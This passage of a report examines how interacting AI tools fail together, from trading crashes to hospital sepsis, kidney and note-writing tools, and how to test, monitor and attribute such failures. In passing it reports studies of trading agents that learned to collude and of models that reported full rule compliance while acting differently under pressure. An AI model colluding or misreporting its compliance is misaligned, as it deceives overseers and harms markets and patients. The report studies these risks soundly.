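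Which markets a pause covers also matters. In 2010, the E-mini stopped while shares kept trading, and CME Group asked for uniform rules across markets. A common pause would prevent trading from moving to markets that are still open, but it would also stop sound trading.

Since 2018, the European Union has required algorithmic traders to have a stop switch, which turns off one firm's trading and must cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The switch can't reverse completed trades, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the shares. Knight Capital's failure also shows why stopping a system is safer than trying to repair it while it runs. Removing the newest code is often a good first response to a fault, but at Knight the older version was at fault.

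None of these safeguards has ended sudden crashes. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013 and another in 2019. The 2013 crash came after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Many traders and programs responded to the same false report, a common-cause error that no limit on a single firm's orders would have caught.

### AI agents that trade

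The algorithms in these incidents mostly followed fixed rules. Software that learns its own strategy, or that uses a language model to choose trades, could make loops harder to predict. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both warnings describe possible risks rather than findings from a live market.

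Experimental results are more mixed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), let trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to hold back from competing and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. They did this either by punishing rivals that traded too aggressively or, more simply, by acquiring the same bias against aggressive trading because they learned in the same way. Language-model agents in Anthropic's simulated market likewise matched each other's prices when they had no private channel.

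In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and copied the crowd less than people had. But they followed the crowd when the researchers guided them to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice. Instructions can therefore matter as much as the model, so a firm should test its agents with the same instructions it will use in deployment.

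All three experiments used artificial markets with few kinds of participant, so they can't show how likely a crash is. They do suggest that a regulator or firm should watch for quiet coordination as well as sudden falls, because a price band won't detect agents that keep prices steady and too high.

### What carries over to slower workflows

The speed of a loop determines whether a person can stop it. In the lamp example, prices grow tenfold in 31 rounds. If the shops update once a day, that takes a month, and an employee who checks the price weekly will notice in time. If they update once a second, it takes half a minute, and only an automatic limit will help.

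Hospitals also have slow loops that don't run through patients' records. Suppose a clinic's booking tool adds extra patients to make up for the missed appointments that another tool predicts. The extra patients lengthen the waits, more people stay away, and the second tool raises its forecast. A cap on extra bookings would stop this, and so would a manager who checked the waiting times each month.

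Several of the trading lessons don't depend on speed. A system that limits each item should also limit the total. A warning that nobody can override should not be buried among hundreds that anyone can override. A field or flag that programmers reuse may still have its old meaning somewhere, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found when renamed orders broke its alert rules. ("Monitoring the running workflow and tracing failures" covers version tracking.) The rule about linked orders also applies on a hospital ward, where software that stops a patient's old blood thinner but blocks the new one leaves the patient without either drug.

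The five-second pause gave fast trading programs enough time to send new orders, but no doctor could reassess a patient that quickly. A pause in a hospital has to last until a person has checked the cause, and staff need another way to do the tool's work in the meantime. If staff switch off a sepsis alert, for example, nurses need to know to go back to checking for sepsis themselves.

Agents in an office or hospital can act as fast as trading software, even when the work around them is slow. They can flood a shared system with requests, as Anthropic's competing agents did. Agents that send orders, claims or bookings should have a hard limit on actions per minute, and a separate program should compare their actions with the inputs that prompted them. If one signed note produces forty insurance claims, the program should hold them all and call the person on duty, who needs the authority to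 switch the agent off before finding out the cause.

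## Testing the combination before approval

Limits and stop switches contain a harmful interaction once it has begun. A joint test can find it earlier by comparing the results of using the tools together with the results of using each tool alone and using none. Cheap tests on stored cases should come first, and tests that involve patients should come last, when most of the faults should be gone.

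| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Overlapping alerts, conflicting advice, errors that two tools share | Anything that depends on how staff respond, or on treatment that changes later data |
| Simulation | Delays in a queue, shortages of staff or beds, feedback loops | Links that nobody built into the model |
| Planted faults | Errors that pass from one tool to the next, and whether anyone catches them | How often such errors occur |
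| Shadow running | Faults in live data, the real timing and number of alerts | How people respond to alerts |
| Limited launch | Ignored alerts, workarounds, extra work | Rare harms, and whether the tools caused a change |
| Controlled trial | The combined effect on patients, by any route | Which route was responsible |

### Tests that need no live patients

In a replay, the hospital runs the same past admissions with neither tool, with each alone and with both. When both run, each tool has to receive the output the other produced during the replay. If the drug-interaction checker reads a medicine list that staff compiled before the note-writing tool arrived, the replay won't reproduce the missing warfarin. The hospital would need to run recorded conversations through the note-writing tool, build the list from its drafts and give that list to the checker.

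Adding a simulated workflow shows whether staff could act on the results. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, replayed 19,331 surgical admissions in Los Angeles to compare models that predict readmission. In one version, a clinician could see eight high-risk patients every Monday. Three models were about equally accurate, but with one, the clinician saw 155 patients who were later readmitted, compared with 86 and 91 with the others. That model could score patients from the end of surgery, while the other two could score them only on the day of discharge, which was seldom a Monday. If two tools selected patients for the same eight places, the simulation could also count how many of one tool's patients the other displaced.

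Such studies are rare. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review, reports that fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of decision-support software simulated the wider course of care, and that these few neglected staff well-being. A simulation also needs a figure for how often staff follow each tool's advice. If the modeller assumes 60% whether one tool is running or five, the simulation can't show alert fatigue. The multi-QuCAD experiments on radiology queues have similar limits.

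Planting faults means introducing a known error and watching where it goes. In a test copy of the record system, the hospital could delete warfarin from a draft note, feed one false blood result to two tools, or switch off a tool without telling the others. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggest judging an error by its frequency, the chance that somebody notices it, the chance that they then correct it, and its effect on patients. Planted faults can supply the two middle figures. If 2% of notes omit a drug, and staff notice 60% of planted omissions and correct 90% of those they notice, the share of notes that would still carry the error is

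0.02 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92%

The 2% has to come from real notes.

Researchers can also plant faults to test how people respond. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists believed they were trying out several AI programs for chest X-rays, but the programs did not exist. A researcher had chosen the "AI" result for every image and so controlled which results were wrong. With two pretend tools, a hospital could make the first wrong on some cases, the second wrong on others, and both wrong on a third set, to test whether agreement on a wrong result does more damage than a single error. People who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift, so the results probably overstate their performance a little.

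### Shadow running and limited launch

In a shadow run, the tools process live cases, but the people who act on those cases don't see the output. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, ran twelve models this way for five weeks in Stanford's hospital record system. When a clinician ordered a blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All twelve models had a lower AUC than on stored records, by 0.01 to 0.08. The patients may have changed, the live and stored databases did not match perfectly, and some stored data may not have been available when the clinician placed the order. A late or missing input could cause errors in two tools at once, and a replay of stored records would not show this.

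Shadow running tests interactions in only one direction. If tool A is live while B runs in shadow, the hospital can see how A's effect on patients changes B's accuracy, but not how B would affect A, because B's hidden output doesn't distract anyone or enter the record. To test a handoff, the hospital has to run the later tool in shadow as well and give it the earlier tool's hidden output.

A silent trial also can't show how a tool changes the person using it, because the output is hidden. Brady and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had help from a polyp-detection tool moved their eyes less while watching video of the bowel, and more often misread normal tissue. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported accuracy, and relatively few discussed how people would use the tool. The review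 found no formal guidelines for these trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the researchers want international ones.

A limited launch is the first chance to observe real responses. The hospital decides which results would make it switch the tools off, then turns them on in one or two wards, including at night. Starting the tools on different dates helps show which one caused a problem, but sicker patients or new staff could still explain a change.

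One remedy is to introduce the tools to wards in random order until every ward has them, and compare the wards that have them with those still waiting. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* describes a four-arm trial of this type, which tested two electronic prompts for intensive-care staff at 10 hospitals. The prompts were not AI tools, but the same design would suit a pair of AI tools.

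### The two-by-two trial

A two-by-two trial randomly assigns patients to one of four groups, which get no tool, A, B or both. Suppose that, among patients who have a certain condition, doctors miss these shares of diagnoses:

| | Without B | With B | Effect of adding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10% | 7% | 3 points fewer |
| With A | 7% | 8% | 1 point more |

Tool A and tool B each help when used alone. But a hospital that already has tool A and adds tool B will miss more diagnoses than before, perhaps because doctors search less carefully when two tools have found nothing.

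If *m* is the share missed in each group, the interaction is

*m*(both) − *m*(A) − *m*(B) + *m*(none) = 8 − 7 − 7 + 10 = 4 percentage points

Doctors with both tools missed 8% of diagnoses, but would have missed 4% if the two benefits had added up.

A simpler study could easily give the wrong answer. A hospital that bought both tools together and compared the results with the previous year would see misses fall from 10% to 8% and be satisfied, even though it would miss fewer cases with either tool alone. A trial of B in a hospital where half the patients already had A would find an average benefit of 1 point, which would not be the actual effect in either half.

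But the interaction can be above zero even when the second tool helps. Each tool here removes 30% of misses when used alone. If B also removed 30% of the misses that A left, doctors with both would miss 4.9%, and B would be well worth adding. The formula would still give an interaction of 0.9 points. A committee therefore needs to see both the interaction and a direct comparison between using both tools and using the better one alone.

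Interactions are expensive to detect. Suppose *N* patients with the condition are split equally among the four groups, and *σ*² is the variance of one patient's result (assumed to be the same in every group). The main effect of A, meaning its average effect with and without B, compares one half of the patients with the other half. The variance of that estimate is

*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2) = 4*σ*²/*N*

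The interaction adds and subtracts the results of four groups, each with only *N*/4 patients, so its variance is

4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4) = 16*σ*²/*N*

That is four times as large, so the trial needs four times as many patients to estimate an interaction as precisely as a main effect. With the miss rates above, the trial needs about 1,440 patients with the condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 4 points, and about 5,760 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points. If one patient in 20 has the condition, about 115,000 patients have to enter the trial to detect that interaction. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many patients as detecting the main effect.

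The comparison that matters most to the hospital with A, 7% against 8%, is even harder because it would require about 10,900 patients with the condition in each of those two groups.

Assigning patients to the groups can be easy. According to *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, software at one hospital switched off a commercial tool for a random half of chest CT scans and showed the radiologist a notice instead. Switching each of two tools on or off at random, independently, for each scan would create the four groups. This works for tools that only measure or mark an image, but not for tools that compete for a doctor's attention, because a doctor worn out by alerts about the patients with both tools will be just as tired when seeing the others. It also doesn't work for tools that sort a queue, because moving one patient forward delays the rest.

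In those cases, the trial has to assign whole wards or whole weeks to each group. Patients in one ward tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between patients in the same ward, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that assigns patients individually (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98).

### Trials of real combinations

Two searches of PubMed, a database of medical research, and three web searches found one trial that compared using each of two AI tools alone, both together, and neither. The searches covered only medicine, and some were narrow, so other trials may well exist.

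*Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which took place at a hospital in Wuhan in 2020. The researchers randomly assigned patients having a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and analysed data from 1,076 of them. One tool drew a box around suspected polyps. The other showed how fast the doctor was withdrawing the camera, because doctors who hurry see less of the bowel wall. The researchers wanted to know whether two displays at once would overload the doctor.

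| Tools in use | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.76% |
| Detection tool | 21.27% |
| Speed tool | 24.54% |
| Both | 30.60% |

The interaction is 30.60 − 21.27 − 24.54 + 14.76 = −0.45 points. Higher rates are better here, so the benefit of using both tools together was very slightly smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. There was no sign of overload, and the examinations took about as long with both tools as with none.

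But the margin of error around that −0.45 is about 10 points either way. The tools could interfere with each other badly or reinforce each other strongly, and a trial of this size might not show it. The trial would have needed about 8,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction.

Yao and colleagues concluded that the speed tool improved results with the detection tool, but that adding the detection tool to the speed tool made no significant difference. They suggest that slower withdrawal had already given doctors time to spot the polyps. But adding the detection tool raised the rate by practically the same amount without the speed tool (6.5 points) as with it (6.1 points). Only the first increase was statistically significant, and that difference in significance doesn't call for an explanation of this kind.

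The doctors knew which tools were on and may have tried harder, and all the patients came from one hospital. A detection tool's benefit doesn't always carry over to other patients. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports on a trial of another detection tool at nine European centres, in people with an inherited risk of bowel cancer. If one tool's effect can vary this much between groups of patients, the interaction between two tools probably can too.

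Combinations can also do better than their parts. The ASCO Post's *Two pronged nudges result in timely conversations around priorities of cancer care* describes a trial that prompted cancer clinicians, their patients, both or neither to discuss the patient's priorities. The share of patients who had such a conversation ranged from 22.3% to 32.5% across the four groups, and only the group with both prompts did significantly better than the group with neither. The prompts were reminders rather than AI tools, but a hospital that tested each one alone might have dropped both.

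### What approval covers

The FDA clears a product for a stated use. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the supplier shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any not linked there.

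*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of heart-scan software, pointed out that clearance also doesn't show that two current products give comparable results. A supplier can put several functions into one product and seek clearance for it, as Aidoc did with its 14 conditions. But when a hospital combines tools from five suppliers, nobody submits the combination to the FDA.

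Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market (the provider) must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. High-risk systems include many medical devices. The provider's monitoring after launch must also analyse these interactions where relevant. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require either of them to test the particular set of tools used on a ward.

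These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. A hospital buying a tool now could write the provider's duties into the contract.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance. Its seven areas include governance, monitoring, safety event reporting, risk assessment and staff training. Testing tools in combination is not one of the seven, though it would fit easily under risk assessment.

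Brady and colleagues say each site would ideally test a tool on its own data and retest it after any relevant change to the software or equipment, though they concede that rigorous local testing may not be feasible. They cite a breast-screening tool whose update changed the recall rate so much that its threshold had to be reset.

### Which combinations to test

Suppliers have a reasonable case against compulsory joint tests. They can't know what else a hospital runs, and twenty tools can be combined in over a million ways. A two-by-two trial may need thousands of patients, and one of the tools may be updated before the trial ends. Meanwhile, patients go without a tool that might have helped them.

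But if nobody tests any combination, the hospital and its patients bear the risk. The hospital can't inspect most of the models, and it may assume that a regulator has checked the combination when none was asked to. The suppliers' argument is a good one against testing everything or running trials for every pair, but it is much weaker against spending an afternoon testing a combination with deliberately planted faults.

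For replays, a method from software testing keeps the number of runs small. It chooses setups so that every pair of tools appears in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six setups are enough for the hospital's five tools:

| Setup | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Sepsis alert, note-writing tool, drug checker |
| 3 | Sepsis alert, kidney-injury model, drug checker |
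| 4 | Sepsis alert, kidney-injury model, image triage tool |
| 5 | Kidney-injury model, image triage tool, note-writing tool |
| 6 | Image triage tool, note-writing tool, drug checker |

Testing twenty tools this way takes only eight setups. The method finds pairs that plainly fail together, such as two tools that block each other's orders, but it doesn't measure small effects. It can also miss a limit that the tools exceed only when four or five run together. None of the six setups has all five tools on, so the hospital should add a seventh that does.

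With live patients, the hospital needs to test even fewer combinations, because it plans to use only one combination. It can compare the full set of tools with the set without one tool, starting with the tool that staff trust least. Each comparison shows what the removed tool contributes alongside the others, which is what a buyer needs to know. In the two-by-two example, removing either tool from the pair would have reduced misses from 8% to 7%.

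The table of pairs shows where to look more closely. The hospital can then use the cheapest test that could reveal each problem:

| What to test | First test | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Note-writing tool with the drug checker or kidney-injury model | Delete a drug from draft notes | If nobody restores it before the next tool runs |
| Sepsis alert with the drug checker | Send every suggested order through the checker | If it misses a known clash |
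| Kidney-injury model with the drug checker | Give doctors written cases and see which drug they choose instead | If they often choose an unsafe one |
| Sepsis alert with the kidney-injury model | Replay past cases and count the conflicts | If conflicts are common, or the two specialists disagree about the rule |
| Alerts from all five tools | Shadow running, to count alerts in the busiest hour | Always, with a limited launch to measure responses |

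Only the sepsis and kidney tools might justify a two-by-two trial, because both influence the same treatment and a mistake in either direction can kill. One hospital would probably see too few cases, so it would have to join others that use the same two tools. If it can't, it should launch the tools in stages under the fluid rule, and the approval should record that nobody has measured their combined effect on patients.

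## Monitoring the running workflow and tracing failures

A joint test shows how the workflow performed on the day of the test. Afterwards, suppliers update their tools, staff find shortcuts and the mix of patients changes, so the hospital has to keep measuring how the tools work together. It also needs records that let someone explain a failure.

Many hospitals don't yet monitor even single AI tools. In 2024, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI tools after launch, and most of those lacked continuous checks for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. An informatics chief interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything." Existing monitoring is typically built around one workflow or use case,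 as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes of radiology, so it is poorly suited to overseeing a whole hospital.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | Deaths, missed diagnoses and time to treatment for all patients with a condition, flagged or not | Something has gone wrong, but not necessarily in a tool |
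| Alerts per person | Alerts from all tools to one doctor or nurse, per shift and in the busiest hour | A rise may mean that staff are missing alerts |
| Disagreement | Share of shared decisions on which two tools conflict | After a rise, check for a changed input. After a sudden fall, check whether one tool has stopped or now reads the other's output |
| Overrides | Share of recommendations that staff reject, and how often they were right | A fall may mean better advice or less careful reading |
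| Delay to unflagged cases | Wait for urgent cases that no tool flagged | A rise may mean that flagged cases are pushing them back |

Lists of monitoring indicators usually apply to one tool at a time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, for example, includes alert volume, override rates and response time in its indicators for an AI system.

An override rate of 2% could come from an excellent tool or from staff who approve everything. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the work that people approve and counting how many they catch. They also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how old the oldest waiting item is.

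### Normal dashboards and worse care

Suppose that 100 patients a month have sepsis, and that in March the hospital set its image triage tool to look for six more conditions. The tool finds them as accurately as its supplier promised. (The figures are invented.)

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert: cases flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Kidney-injury model: cases flagged | 75% | 76% |
| Image triage tool: wait for flagged scans | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
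| Note-writing tool: drafts signed without changes | 88% | 91% |
| Drug checker: known clashes caught in a weekly test | 99% | 99% |
| Alerts per doctor per shift, all tools | 20 | 34 |
| Flagged sepsis patients treated within an hour | 56 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Unflagged sepsis patients treated within an hour | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All sepsis patients treated within an hour | 66 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

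The first five rows come from the tools' own dashboards, and none is cause for concern. The note-writing tool even seems to have improved, though doctors may be reading its drafts less carefully. The damage shows only in the last four rows, and no supplier has a reason to collect that data.

The hospital would be slow to detect a problem from deaths alone. If deaths rose from 15 to 18 in a month, it couldn't tell the rise from chance, because a count of that size typically varies by three or four. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall from 66 to 46 patients treated in time.

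### How an update to one tool breaks another

A tool can come to depend on another's mistakes. Suppose a note-writing tool used to write "Medicines: none" whenever a conversation did not cover medicines. This was wrong, but the program that updates the medicine list was written to ignore "none" and keep the old list. A new version of the note-writing tool correctly writes "not discussed". The program doesn't recognise the phrase, finds no drug names and clears the list, so the drug checker stops warning about warfarin even though the notes are now more accurate.

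Retraining the second tool on the first tool's new output doesn't always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases in which improving the first tool's model makes the second tool's model perform worse, even after retraining. The improved output may require a more complicated rule than the second model can express, or more training examples than its owner has.

Language models add another difficulty because the supplier may change the model while the hospital changes nothing. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that a new model version can make a whole system regress or improve, and that mechanisms built around the old model's weaknesses can become redundant. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Claude added explanations when asked for code only, wrapped their output in extra data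 or used the wrong programming language. Another tool reading that output could fail even if the content was right. One database function passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, with the same model. The paper suggests that the supplier may have changed the model without notice, but with only one function tested on two days, the difference could also be ordinary variation in the model's output.

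A new model's own report that it follows the rules is no substitute for a test. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same instructions and memory and ran them 5,760 times in 12 regulated fields. Each model's self-report showed full compliance, but the models' decisions differed under pressure, and some model swaps changed an agent's behaviour much more than others.

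The broken alert rules at the Department of Veterans Affairs seem to be the only published hospital case of one AI tool's update breaking another. But changes elsewhere in a hospital also affect AI tools. Google's mammography tool needed a new threshold when it ran at 12 sites because the data differed from the earlier test data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) lists equipment and software upgrades among the causes of failures long after launch, and notes that suppliers don't always monitor their products. Hospitals should therefore put a new scanner through the same procedure as a new model.

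### A procedure for updates

The contract should require the supplier to announce each change, say what it affects and keep the old version available for a set time. The hospital should use a fixed version and record it with every output, as *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. The hospital should also announce its own changes, including new thresholds and renamed fields, and use the inventory to find which other owners to tell.

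The next step is to rerun the joint test on stored cases, including the planted faults. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

*D* = share of test cases for which *g*(old version) ≠ *g*(new version)

Here *g* is the type of outcome, such as "warn" or "don't warn". The hospital should calculate *D* for the tool that changed and for every tool downstream. Suppose that in 1,000 replayed conversations, the new note-writing tool leads the drug checker to drop 12 warnings and add 3. *D* is 1.5%, and a pharmacist can read all 15 cases. The total number of warnings would understate the change, because it falls by only 9, perhaps from 120 to 111. A high *D* isn't necessarily bad, since the changes may be corrections. *D* also doesn't count a warning that still appears but now names the wrong drug, so somebody has to check the content too.

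Testing each step separately helps find faults sooner. In simulated updates, *AgentEval* (2026) needed a quarter as many test cases when it scored every step as when it scored only final results. During its pilot, a team replaced a structured instruction with free text, which worsened the account-lookup step and, in turn, later steps. The team restored the old instruction within hours. Of the 23 warnings in the pilot, 8 were genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false.

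Some faulty updates will still pass screening. The screening step in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), tested on software for robots and other embodied agents, accepted all 18 sound versions and stopped 18 of 24 faulty ones. The six it missed were marginal cases, which is why the paper's method adds a sandbox, shadow running and live monitoring after screening. A hospital can run the new version in shadow, then on one ward, then everywhere. It should change only one tool at a time.

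Before release, somebody has to write down which results will trigger a rollback and who can order it. The hospital should restore a set of versions that previously worked together, because returning only one tool to its old version can create a new mismatch. Knight Capital increased its losses by trying to remove its newest code. Rollback also doesn't repair records, so if the new version cleared 200 medicine lists, they stay empty until someone restores them. If a supplier has already retired the old model, the only fallback may be to do the work by hand.

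### Why it is hard to say what caused a failure

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why people can fail to identify the agent that caused a bad outcome. The record may be incomplete, for example because a supplier holds part of it. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

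Better logs help with the first two. When several organisations are involved, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared way of identifying agents and a log that nobody can secretly alter, with each organisation signing the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to its account, though it doesn't prove that an action took place. When harm has no decisive step, an investigator can at most name the whole group of agents.

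Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see where the errors began. Agents had reused the original error a median of five times before the failure became visible. The first fault usually came early, about a fifth of the way through a run. It was a wrong decision made with adequate information in 42% of the runs and an invented fact or result in 26%.

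In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

The study also judged which controls could have seen and reached each error:

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
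|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside world | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping a run that makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Label of origin on stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |

Source labels were most useful against invented facts, because a system can refuse to store a claim that has no source. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the error came from a plan, task description or stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

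Wang and colleagues did not test these judgements by rerunning any system with a control added. A Claude model did the annotation, and they did not check how well it agreed with human annotators. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks that hardly interacted with real outside systems.

### How well AI finds the faulty step

Most of those runs came from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps adjust would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the correct answer. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

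In 2025, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. More recent results are much better:

| Method | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Tracing how errors spread, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Best commercial model, simply asked | 52.4% | 39.3% |
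| Following handoffs back from the result, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |

The first two rows come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026). The CoLFA method also identified the right agent in 69.6% of all runs.

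The rows aren't strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often won't have, while Liao and colleagues did not. The 39.3% comes from long runs that averaged 29 steps, compared with about 52 in the full benchmark. Luo and colleagues report a best result of 23.6% on a newer benchmark whose runs average 156 steps.

The labels also have problems. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when a content filter crashed the system. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark attributes the failure to an agent other than the one that crashed, so a method can score well by identifying the wrong part of the system.

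For now, an AI investigator can suggest where to look, and a person should test the suggestion. It helps to check how each agent used the information it received. In *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), this check raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while a map of which steps depended on which gave mixed results. In one example, a calculation gave the right pair of cities, but the next agent misread it.

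### Working backwards from a bleed

Suppose the 74-year-old patient has a serious bleed three days after starting ciprofloxacin. The drug checker gave no warning, so the investigator works back through the medicine list, the signed note and the draft. None of the three mentions warfarin, but the recording does, which means the note-writing tool left it out.

That establishes the path of the error but not each tool's part in it. The investigator therefore sets up a test copy with the versions and records in use that day, and changes one thing at a time (with invented results):

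| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the checker a list with warfarin | It warns | The checker's rule works |
| Add warfarin to the draft note | The list includes it and the checker warns | The omission was decisive |
| Run the recording 100 times through the current and previous note-writing tools | The current version omits warfarin 30 times, the previous one 4 times | A recent update made the omission more likely |
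| Remove the kidney advice | The order for gentamicin stands | The advice prompted the switch to ciprofloxacin |
| Remove the sepsis alert | There is no suggested order, and treatment probably starts later | The alert began the sequence |
| Remove the image triage alert | The other tools' outputs stay the same | Any effect came through the doctor's attention |

A tool can contribute to a failure without being at fault. Removing the kidney advice would probably have prevented this bleed, but the patient might then have lost her kidneys.

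Software can't replay the doctor's review of the draft. To test whether alerts could have made the doctor miss the error, the hospital could ask 40 doctors to check the same draft against a summary of the conversation, and interrupt half of them with alerts. If 12 of the 20 uninterrupted doctors and 7 of the 20 interrupted ones notice the missing drug, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the investigator should record the alerts as a possible cause.

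Changing one thing at a time can hide real faults or make too many agents look responsible. If the checker's warfarin rule had also been switched off, restoring only the drug to the list or only the rule would have produced no warning, so both faults would have looked harmless. When no single change helps, the investigator should try pairs. With the five service agents that together exceed the compensation cap, removing any one brings the total back within it, so all five look decisive. An investigator following the benchmark's convention would blame whichever agent paid first, which wouldn't help anyone fix the system.

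The investigation should also cover other patients. If the update made omissions more common, other lists are probably missing drugs, and the hospital can find the errors by comparing every list changed since the update with pharmacy records.

### Who answers for a joint failure

In the warfarin case, the supplier sold a tool whose drafts need checking, the hospital bought tools that had passed their tests, and the doctor was answering several alerts at once, so each can blame the others. A patient can't sue the combination of tools and has to show that a particular person or organisation was negligent or that a particular product was defective.

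The hospital is often the easiest to hold responsible, because it chose and connected the tools. Here it let signed notes fill the medicine list without a check. The doctor signed an inaccurate note, and a court would usually ask whether a reasonable doctor would have caught the omission. The supplier's position is weaker if it released the update without notice. In the United States, state law governs most such claims. Some states let a patient recover the full amount from any one responsible party, while others divide it by each party's share of the fault.

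The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that a defect caused harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it, which comes close to describing an interaction. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also presume a defect if a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence. Claims that the hospital or doctor was careless still depend on each country's law.

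Cases outside hospitals suggest that courts look for the people who set up the conditions for a failure as well as the last person to act. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. Spanish courts later held the American makers of the collision-avoidance system liable to victims' families. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger a wrong answer, even though the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Financial regulators also fined Knight Capital and Citigroup, the firms that ran the faulty systems.

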